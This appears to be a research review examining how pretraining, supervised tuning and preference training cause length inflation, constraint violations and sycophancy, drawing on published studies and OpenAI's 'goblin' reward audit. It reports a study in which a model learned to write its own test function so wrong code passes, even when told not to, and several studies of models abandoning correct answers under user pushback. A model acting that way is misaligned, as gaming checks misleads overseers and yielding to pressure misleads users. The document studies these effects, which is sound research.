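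Most of this evidence is about the reasoning before the final answer. A user who asks for at most 50 words usually means the answer, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily break the limit.

### Rescaling changes the judge

Some methods that look like new algorithms also change the reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compares ordinary GRPO with group relative reward rescaling, using a Skywork reward model for both. Ordinary GRPO lengthened Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. Rescaling the reward raised the score to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens.

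The doubling in length was therefore unnecessary for the higher score. But this does not show that GRPO's update rule caused it, because the new method multiplies each reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length),

where the average is over answers to the same prompt and α is 0.33. Suppose the reward model gives 0.9 to an answer of twice the average length and 0.8 to one of average length. After rescaling, the scores are 0.54 and 0.60, so the shorter answer wins. The policy has in effect been given a different judge, and the changed scores then alter every update.

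The GRPO formula in this study also omits the division that Liu and colleagues criticise, so if the code matches the formula, that division did not cause the doubling. Rescaling provides better evidence about what a length penalty can do than about whether the algorithm lengthens answers.

### Random rewards as a control

A more direct test of the algorithm is to keep it and replace the judge's scores with coin flips, which on average favour no answer over another. Any drift that still occurs must come from the algorithm, the starting policy and the training prompts, or from chance.

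Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little or got worse under random rewards.

The Qwen model's style also changed. About 65% of its answers contained Python code as part of the reasoning before training, and more than 90% did afterwards, although the model could not run the code. The starting model was right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it did not, so using code more often could have raised accuracy. A similar change could mislead studies of overshoot, because a starting policy that usually writes lists or long explanations might come to write them almost always, even if no judge prefers them.

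In the revised version of the study, Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, which can favour what a policy already tends to do. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability, a token that starts at 1% gets no further upward push once it reaches 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% would have to reach 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never blocks its increases, but it can still block decreases below 72%. As a result, random pushes up and down need not cancel out.

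Other researchers dispute this explanation:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation and looks for the layers of the network involved.
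- Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains beyond contaminated settings. They argue that clipping makes outputs less varied but that this alone does not improve them. In their account, a stronger model loses less from random rewards because it gives fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

A newer replication makes a single explanation less likely. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. The earlier checkpoint, from the end of pretraining, generated the answers and gained 0.6 points on average. The later one, taken shortly afterwards during training on more specialised data, gained 4.5 points on average, but in one run it rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The problems were synthetic, so leaked test questions cannot fully explain the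 gains.

The prompt affected accuracy even when it contained no real problem. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained another checkpoint that started at 20.5% accuracy. The best of 32 runs ended at 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the instruction was removed. A random-reward control therefore needs the same prompts and starting policy as the main experiment, and several runs.

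### How much drift the control can rule out

None of these results includes a violation rate under random rewards, but such a control would be easy to interpret, at least in part. Suppose violations rise from 20% to 38% with the real judge and to an average of 24% with random scores. Then 4 of the 18 percentage points occur without any information from the judge. If the effects add, the other 14 points, or 78% of the increase, require scores that depend on the answers.

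The judge might be rewarding useful facts in longer answers, so those 14 points may not be due to bias. The random run can also miss algorithm effects that appear only with informative scores. In GRPO, coin flips penalise answers of any given length as much as they encourage them, so the effects of dividing by length cancel on average. With a real judge, these effects may not cancel, because low-scoring and high-scoring answers may differ in length.

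Shuffling the judge's scores among answers to the same prompt would keep the scores' size and spread but remove their information about the answers. Another run could use a program that rewards correctness and ignores length. If answers still broke more word limits in that run, a length preference in the judge would not be needed to explain the increase.

### Crossing judges with algorithms

The most informative design would train the same starting policy with every combination of two judges and two algorithms. Here are invented violation rates for a policy that violates constraints 20% of the time before training.

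| Judge | Aggressive algorithm | Gentle algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers long answers | 38% | 26% |
| Does not prefer long answers | 22% | 21% |

The second row shows that the algorithms hardly differ without the judge's length preference, so the 12-point gap in the first row arises mainly because the gentle algorithm exploits that preference less. Someone who ran only the first row might conclude that the judge wasn't the cause. If the second row were instead 34% and 22%, the aggressive algorithm would be causing most of the increase even without the length preference.

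Çağatan and colleagues ran only one row, and they did not measure their reward model's preferences about constraints. *A Long Way to Go* supplies part of the other row, but only for length. It reports that PPO with a balanced reward model shortened answers on one dataset. With longer training, a gentle algorithm may eventually exploit the same preference just as fully, so researchers should continue the runs until the violation rates level off or the policies reach the same reward.

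## Following the behaviour through pretraining, supervised tuning and preference training

*Checkpoint tracing* requires no new training runs, whereas crossing judges with algorithms requires many. Some developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. Researchers run the same test on every checkpoint and look for the stage at which a behaviour appears. If the model breaks word limits as often before preference training as after it, there is no overall increase that the judge used in that stage could have caused.

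Researchers have developed this method furthest for sycophancy, and their studies of similar models disagree about where it comes from.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, because people and reward models tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three tests on three open models. The rebuttal test challenges the model's correct answers to maths and medical questions and counts how often it switches to a wrong one. In the opinion test, users describe their beliefs and ask which of two positions the model supports. The advice test measures habits such as validating the user and avoiding direct guidance. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

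| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
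| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the score after SFT is at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

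The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages because it includes whatever the base model already did. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the end of preference training, which accounted for 7.2 of them. For Olmo 3, more than half of the rise came in the last stage, reinforcement learning after DPO. A language model provides some of the rewards in that stage, although developers usually describe it as training on rewards that a program can verify. In the recipe that Ettinger and colleagues published, the language model scores the general chat prompts, which make up almost 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts for the Instruct model. A judge may therefore have contributed to Olmo 3's sycophancy outside the stage labelled preference training.

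The apparent effect of SFT also depends on the starting point. SmolLM3's rebuttal score was 65.9 in the base model, 24.5 at a checkpoint between the base model and SFT, and 53.4 after SFT. SFT therefore more than doubled the rate, although comparing only the base and SFT models would suggest an improvement.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations associated with agreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activates it. Average activation was similar for SFT and preference data, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The volume comparison is hard to interpret because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. In all three model families, the chosen answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones, so the preference data favoured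 sycophancy despite being smaller.

### Deferring to a claim and backing down

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. The checkpoints came from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" comes before the question, and in the other, the user objects after the model has answered.

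They also separate the influence of a claim from how firmly the model held its answer. For a model's own answer a and a suggested answer x,

gap = log p(a) − log p(x),

and the *push* is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this gap. The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a gap of 1.1 in log-probability. After post-training, the probabilities are 98% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. A suggestion that shifts the gap by 2 in both models changes the first model's answer but not the second's. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had removed the sycophancy, although the suggestion shifts both models equally. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, post-training multiplied the top answer's typical lead over the runner-up by about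 2 to 20.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt and already gave more weight to some sources than to others. Yao and colleagues compared pairs of suggestions, such as one from a professor and one from an unreliable stranger, in each base model and its released descendant. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the same suggestion had more influence in both models.

Backing down developed differently. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even when the two were equally confident in the answer. But the behaviour was already present after SFT, so the difference from base models is not evidence that preference training in particular caused it. In Tülu 3, it was strongest after SFT, and DPO reduced it, which matches the rebuttal scores in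 the table. In OLMo 2, it kept growing at every stage after SFT.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), a larger study covering 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, complicates this division. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. They then compared how often the model changed the verdict after the user disagreed and after a neutral remark. In most lineages, both deference and backing down were present before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, disagreement raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining phase. This effect grew to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of the next phase, when the developers added instruction data. In Apertus v1 8B, the effect rose from 10 to 27 points at SFT.

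The two studies therefore disagree about backing down in base models, but they measured slightly different things. Yao and colleagues had each model defend its own factual answer, while Huang and Cai had models defend a moral verdict that someone else had written. A model may give up an answer more easily if it would not have chosen that answer itself.

Huang and Cai also found that averages can hide large changes. Post-training raised average yielding in some lineages and lowered it in others, but it had more effect on *which* questions a model yielded on. For Tülu 3 8B, they tried to predict this pattern in the final model from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how each checkpoint behaves without pressure. Using the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while using another model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Similarly,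 the average rate of constraint violations might stay at 20% across checkpoints while a policy starts exceeding limits on essays and stops exceeding them on emails.

### Testing base models in an unfamiliar format

Base models have not learned the chat format that separates a user's turn from the assistant's, so using it can distort comparisons with their post-trained versions. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) counted how often models abandoned a correct answer when the prompt hinted at a wrong one. In chat format, post-training seemed to increase this behaviour in four of six models. But most of the base models could barely answer in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When the researchers gave both versions plain text, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of the four.

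They then fine-tuned the base Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, the resulting model followed hints at least as often as the Tülu 3 model did after SFT on 939,000 examples. The base model evidently had the tendency already, and brief fine-tuning on the chat format was enough to reveal it. Researchers who tested each stage only in chat format would have concluded that the tendency originated in SFT.

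The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 tests on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. In Tülu 3, programs check the answers at this stage, so the increase did not require a judge biased toward agreement. Gupta and colleagues also swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between checkpoints from before and after this stage. The swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. This shows where in the network the stage had its effect, but not which part of the training caused it.

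### Overshoot and neglect may have different histories

"Constraint violation", like "sycophancy", can cover behaviours that arise at different stages of training. The word-limit experiments showed that a policy's default length and its response to a limit are separate quantities.

Suppose a user sets a limit of 150 words. Without a limit, the starting policy would write 200 words. Mentioning the limit shortens its answer by 40%, to 120 words, so it complies. Here are two ways in which training could produce a violation:

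| | Length without a limit | Reduction when the limit is stated | Length with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 words | 40% | 120 words |
| Longer default | 300 words | 40% | 180 words |
| Weaker response to the limit | 200 words | 10% | 180 words |

Both trained policies exceed the limit by 30 words, but only the second has moved towards constraint neglect. Training with a judge that prefers long answers could produce the first policy by lengthening every answer. The second policy's neglect might come from supervised data with few limits, or from a judge that ignores them. Researchers could not tell the two policies apart by tracking the violation rate alone; they would also need to test every checkpoint without the limit.

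Nobody appears to have traced constraint violations in this way. The nearest evidence comes from developers who report benchmark scores after each stage.

### Constraint scores in open recipes

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published their data, checkpoints and scores for three sizes of model trained from Llama 3.1. Ettinger and colleagues did the same for Olmo 3, including the Think models, which reason before answering, and the Instruct models, which do not. The table gives IFEval scores, where a higher score means fewer violations. The Tülu 3 figures use loose scoring, so comparisons are safest within a row.

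| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

Every model finished with a higher score than it had after SFT. If judge bias caused violations in these recipes, something else raised scores by more than the bias lowered them, and direct training on constraints is the obvious candidate. Tülu 3's SFT data include 29,980 examples covering IFEval's 25 types of constraint, and its preference data include more than 85,000 prompts with constraints. In the reinforcement learning stage of both recipes, programs reward the policy for satisfying constraints.

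DPO lowered the scores of both Think models, by 2.0 and 1.4 points on IFEval and by 1.7 and 2.6 points on IFBench. As in the Olmo experiment described earlier, no judge had chosen between the answers in their training pairs. The Instruct models learned partly from pairs that a language model had judged, and their IFEval scores hardly changed, while their IFBench scores rose by 1.9 and 6.6 points. One would expect the opposite if judges were the main problem. But the Instruct recipe also promoted concise answers, which might have helped the models keep to length limits, so the comparison does not rule out judge bias.

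### Rufus-Air and the length of answers

A recipe with more stages makes it possible to see more precisely where the behaviour changes. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model, in eight stages. Its strict IFEval score was 88.3 after SFT, 90.5 after two rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, and 94.5 after a round on instruction following. The final model scored 95.4. The IFBench score rose from 57.8 to 63.8 over the reasoning and coding rounds, although neither trained on constraints.

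The team observed that final answers grew longer during SFT and most of the later training without a matching gain in usefulness. They became shorter only in the instruction-following stage, where total output also fell from about 5,400 to 3,600 tokens. The reward in that stage required an answer to meet every item on a list of necessary conditions. When the team added optional items, bringing the list to about ten, the policy began to write long, redundant answers that tried to cover as many as possible. Because the judge changed within a single stage, this is better evidence than a trace, but the team gives no figures for it.

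The last stage used a public Skywork reward model. In trial runs, instruction following got worse with two of the candidate prompt sets, which is the closest any of these recipes came to the suspected effect. The team also left out prompts with complex constraints because the reward model was unreliable at detecting whether answers satisfied them. In the run that produced the released model, the team filtered the prompts and added a length penalty, and IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, so using a reward model was evidently not enough by itself to cause the damage. The team published no scores for the failed trials, so it is unclear how many more constraints those policies violated, or whether their answers were too long.

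*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that DPO also lengthened the answers of Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, at all three sizes tested. None of the reports on the recipes covered here gives both answer length and violations of upper length limits at each stage.

### Falls that come before the judge

Tracing a behaviour through each training stage can sometimes rule out a possible cause. *TUDUM* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-27B to reason in Turkish. The model's IFEval score fell from 88.6 to 72.9 during SFT, and was 74.9 after 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The drop happened before reinforcement learning, so the reward did not cause it. The first and last scores alone would not have shown this.

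The content of the supervised data can cause such a fall. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model lowered its IFEval score from 72.6 to 62.7, much as imitation did in the checklist study. Fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers left the score at 72.1, so imitation alone was not enough to lower it that far. The drop depended on which answers the model imitated, or perhaps on how many, since the first run used a larger share of the data.

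Whether a training stage appears to improve constraint following can also depend on the test. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares a checkpoint from after SFT with one from after reinforcement learning. The later checkpoint scored 13.9 points higher on IFEval, which is in English, and 14.0 points higher on a translation of it into Indian languages. But on another Indian-language version, the score fell from 40.5 to 33.1.

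### From a stage to a cause

Each training stage changes several things at once. Moving from SFT to DPO, for example, replaces the prompts, answers and training objective, and introduces a judge. Huang and Cai acknowledge that their traces locate changes without isolating their causes. The net change can also hide opposing effects. If practice with constraints raised Tülu 3's IFEval score by 10 points during DPO and a biased judge lowered it by 2, the trace would show an 8-point gain and no sign of the bias.

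The base model's results are especially hard to interpret, since base models may fail to stop generating text. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) gives no IFEval scores for untrained base models because they have no chat template. After reinforcement learning on checkable constraints, the base Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.8, almost as high as the 89.1 its instruction-tuned version scored after the same training. A base model that follows constraints poorly may therefore still have the underlying ability, and its poor adherence may not persist through later training.

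Judges can also influence supervised data. Several of the 17 public datasets in the Rufus-Air recipe contain answers written by other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2, which had already been trained with rewards. If training with a judge led one of those models to pad its answers, a new model could learn the padding during SFT, and a trace would attribute it to the supervised stage. OpenAI has documented a case in which a rewarded style entered supervised data. Yang and colleagues raise the same problem for sycophancy. As a first check, they scored a dataset of human preferences and found that it activated the sycophantic direction less than either the SFT or the preference data did. This is consistent with an influence from earlier models, but the human dataset may differ in many other ways.

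The stages also depend on one another, as the drift formula implies. Supervised tuning might make long answers common enough for a judge to reward. A trace would then show the violations appearing only during preference training.

Leaving out a training stage gives stronger evidence of its effect than tracing the behaviour through it. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model with and without DPO beforehand. The final IFEval score was 82.3 with DPO and 82.8 without it, so the fall during DPO had almost no lasting effect, at least in these single runs. But leaving out DPO also removes its prompts, answers and objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its labels.

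Changing only the labels isolates the judge's effect better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes two DPO runs on answers from models of different sizes. One run always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred, and the other used GPT-4o's preferences. On test prompts without length limits, the policy trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters (roughly 35 words) longer.

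## Working backwards from a finished model: OpenAI's goblins and a prompt experiment

Developers often notice a model's habit only once the model is in use, and then have to work out what caused it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company did this after its models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. These metaphors break no constraint, but the case is useful because OpenAI could inspect its own rewards, which outside researchers can rarely do. Baxi's *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) does examine a constraint, a 35-word limit, and blames RLHF for most violations of it, based on an experiment that changed only the prompt.

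### Goblins under one personality

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. "Goblin" had become 2.75 times as common since the launch and "gremlin" 1.52 times. The company was not especially alarmed, and says the habit may have started earlier.

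GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, and this time the company found that the mentions clustered in one "personality", an optional style that users could select. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

- Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
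- all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Per response, mentions were therefore 26.7 / 0.342, or about 78, times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere.

This does not show that the reward was responsible, because selecting Nerdy also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and called for "playful use of language". Even a model never rewarded for mentioning goblins might mention them more often under those instructions. Users who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more often about fantasy games.

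OpenAI acknowledges that the Nerdy prompt explains part of the quirk. It also argues that a habit learned from a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. But a model could learn goblin jokes from the internet and still produce them only when instructed to be playful. Giving the Nerdy prompt to a checkpoint from before the personality training would show how much of the 78-fold difference the prompt produces by itself.

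### What the reward audit adds

OpenAI then examined the rewards by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing outputs for the same task removes the main objection to the traffic figures. If both outputs respond to the same request and instructions, the prompt cannot explain why one scores higher. The audit therefore shows the first step in the causal claim, that the judge gives the behaviour a higher score.

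OpenAI does not say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them. If the reward had no preference and each dataset were equally likely to go either way, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI found this reward by looking through several, and among ten neutral rewards, the chance that at least one would look this favourable to creatures is about one in eight. A fluke is still unlikely, because the reward that stood out belonged to the personality where the goblins clustered.

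A more important omission is how many points mentioning a goblin added to the score, because the expected drift depends on that and not on the percentage of datasets.

The outputs also differed in more than one word, unlike the edited pairs in matched-pair tests of judges. An answer with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the tone. Either preference could have made goblins more common, but each needs a different fix. A reward that favours playfulness in general would encourage other odd metaphors even after developers had removed the goblins. OpenAI did find raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's other tics, which fits a preference broader than one or two words.

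### Spread beyond the personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the personality training.

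If training raises the goblin rate by the same factor with and without the prompt, the ratio between the two rates doesn't change. For example, if goblins start out in 4% of answers with the prompt and 0.05% without it, tripling both rates brings them to 12% and 0.15%. The rate with the prompt is still 80 times as high. If ChatGPT traffic followed the same pattern, the 78-fold difference mostly reflects the prompt, and the effect of training appears only in the growth of both rates.

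Such a transfer is possible in a real network, although the idealised drift formula leaves it out. But another reward or dataset, used with every prompt, could also have raised both rates together. Retraining without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations.

Other experiments show that such spread sometimes happens. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models, without using a reward, on answers that mentioned goblins. They used the same system prompt in every example, then tested the models under other prompts.

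| Training | Goblins with the training prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

(The first figure in the middle row is for the persona prompt used in the other two rows.) Training under a persona had almost no effect under other prompts when the model didn't already mention goblins. When the model already mentioned them by default, the same training raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 percentage points. If something similar holds for larger models, the effect of the Nerdy training may have spread so well because the model already mentioned goblins in ordinary answers.

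Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment with a reward, in which the learned behavior spread almost completely beyond the training prompt. Under a prompt for programmers, Qwen3-4B learned to write its own test function so that wrong code would pass. It did this in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but a reward for passing a test is very different from a reward for a personality.

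Another check would need no new training. In *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici asks whether compliments and the mentor's tone also increased. If the Nerdy training was affecting ordinary answers, other traits that its reward favoured should have become more common in those answers, along with the goblins.

Given the audit and the parallel rise, the most likely explanation is that the effects of a narrow reward spread beyond the situations it was meant for. The evidence doesn't confirm this, because both observations come from a single training process in which nobody varied the reward. *the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the case as confirmation of this spread in a widely used model.

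### Rewarded answers as supervised data

A reward can also affect later models through their training data. OpenAI says that the example answers for supervised fine-tuning come from humans or existing models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI describes the feedback loop that can result. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The policy then produces the tic more often, and when developers reuse its answers as supervised data, the tic becomes even more common. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

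This is suggestive, but GPT-5.5 had also begun training before OpenAI identified the reward. Its goblins could have come from the supervised data, a reward in its own training, or both.

Finding a habit in the training data does not prove that the model learned it from that data. Rosser and Lee tested this on a checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B from before supervised fine-tuning. They trained it on a sample of about 25,000 supervised examples, ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again on the rest. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with a word such as "feeling", but removing 10% of the data did not stop the model telling users that their feelings were valid. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers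 with bold text.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the earlier checkpoint already had most of these habits, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. Their training runs were small, and mentioning goblins is a much stranger habit than using bold text, so filtering might work better against goblins. In a separate test with deliberately harmful financial advice mixed into the data, removing the examples that a language model flagged eliminated the resulting misbehaviour.

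A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that a model can learn the habit from its training data. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, the interpretability company Goodfire put goblins into the answers of a preference dataset and trained a model on it with DPO. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, in unrelated contexts. This supports the idea that reused answers can spread a tic, but it doesn't show what the Nerdy reward did, because the experiment changed the data and not a reward model.

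### Several repairs at once

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The company attributes the fall to the retirement, so the fall is evidence about the prompt. If responses that had used the personality took on the ordinary rate, total mentions would fall by 65.8% without any change to the model's weights.

OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and barred the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Such an instruction can suppress a habit, but it doesn't show how the model acquired it.

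OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and also filtered creature words out of the training data. A later model with fewer goblins would show that the combination worked, but not whether both changes contributed. Separating their effects would require one run without the reward but with unfiltered data, and another with the original reward but filtered data, and OpenAI reports neither.

### An "RLHF ablation" without retraining

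Baxi starts from a benchmark in which models explain a concept, such as recursion or photosynthesis, in exactly 35 words. The limit stays the same while the length of the prompt varies. Three language models score each answer's compliance with the limit from 0 to 10. The average score was 8.12 for prompts of about 2 words, 6.54 for about 27 words and 8.03 for about 135 words.

Baxi's explanation is that RLHF teaches models to elaborate in order to be helpful. A medium-length prompt would then give a model enough material to elaborate on without making the limit prominent enough to stop it. To test this, Baxi took the medium-length prompts and deleted phrases from the system prompt that encouraged "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" answers, but kept the instruction to write exactly 35 words.

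The nine models' compliance scores, now on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.08–0.29 to 0.95–1.00. Compliance improved in 71 of 72 combinations of model and concept. Baxi calls this an "RLHF ablation" and concludes that helpfulness learned in RLHF is the main cause of violations at this prompt length.

The ablation removed a few phrases from the system prompt, so it tested the effect of those phrases. Every model kept the same weights, including any changes from RLHF. The original prompt asked for an answer that was both comprehensive and 35 words long, which is hard to achieve. A model trained to follow instructions without any judge could have failed in the same way and improved just as much once one of the conflicting requests was gone.

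After the deletion, when nothing in the prompt called for detail, the models kept to the limit almost perfectly. This even counts against one version of the claim, that RLHF gave these models a fixed habit of writing too much, because such a habit should have persisted.

RLHF might still have taught the models to favor a request for detail too much when it conflicts with a limit. Testing this requires models with different weights, such as the published Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after preference training. Researchers could give both versions of the prompt to each checkpoint. If compliance on the conflicting version was 20% at both checkpoints, preference training would not have created the problem. If it fell from 70% to 20% after preference training, something in that stage would have made the conflict worse, and the next step would be to compare different judges.

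The reported numbers also need checking. The method section and the results table for the prompt experiment each list nine models, but only o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini appear in both. The starting scores do not match either. The average for medium-length prompts is 6.54 out of 10 in the main results, or about 0.65, while the nine starting scores in the prompt experiment average 0.18. Baxi reports an average improvement of 598%, but the largest possible improvement from 0.65 is about 53%. The difference in models cannot fully explain this, because according to the text the reasoning models (o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini) stayed above 7.5 out of 10 on these prompts, but they start at 0.29, 0.17 and 0.16 in the table.

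One example raises doubts about the scoring. Asked to describe impressionism in 35 words, GPT-5 used 149 with the original prompt and 24 after the deletion. Baxi calls the 24-word answer near-perfect compliance, but the benchmark's scale gives only 4 or 5 points out of 10 to an answer that misses the target by 11 words. The judges may have treated 35 words as a maximum. They agreed very closely with one another, but they could still have agreed on a wrong count.

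### Auditing for broken limits

A developer could apply OpenAI's method to word limits, and some steps would be easier. The developer would search the saved training outputs for requests that state a limit, use a program to sort the answers to each request into complying and violating ones, and compare their scores under every reward signal. If violating answers scored 0.4 points higher on average under a helpfulness reward and no higher under the others, the helpfulness reward would be the most likely cause. Matched pairs could then show whether it rewarded length itself.

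Such an audit requires the rewards and several outputs for the same task. Outsiders usually have neither, so their conclusions are weaker. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on words that language models overuse, such as "delve". Comparisons between models suggest that preference training may contribute to the overuse, but the mechanism remains unsettled.

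Working backwards also requires someone to notice the habit first. *the goblins are the paperclips* points out that the goblins were easy to find because a search for one noun reveals them. Overshoot is somewhat harder to spot, because a long answer is a violation only if the request contains a limit, and a program has to identify that limit before it can check the answer against it.

Even after the audit, proving the reward's effect would require a rerun that changed only the suspect reward. Such reruns are feasible for at least some models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, when it investigated rewards that had mistakenly taken the model's written reasoning into account. Other researchers can also run such tests on open models. Ai2 (2026),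 the institute that develops Olmo, describes how Goodfire used Ai2's published data, checkpoints and training recipes to change one component at a time and measure the effect.

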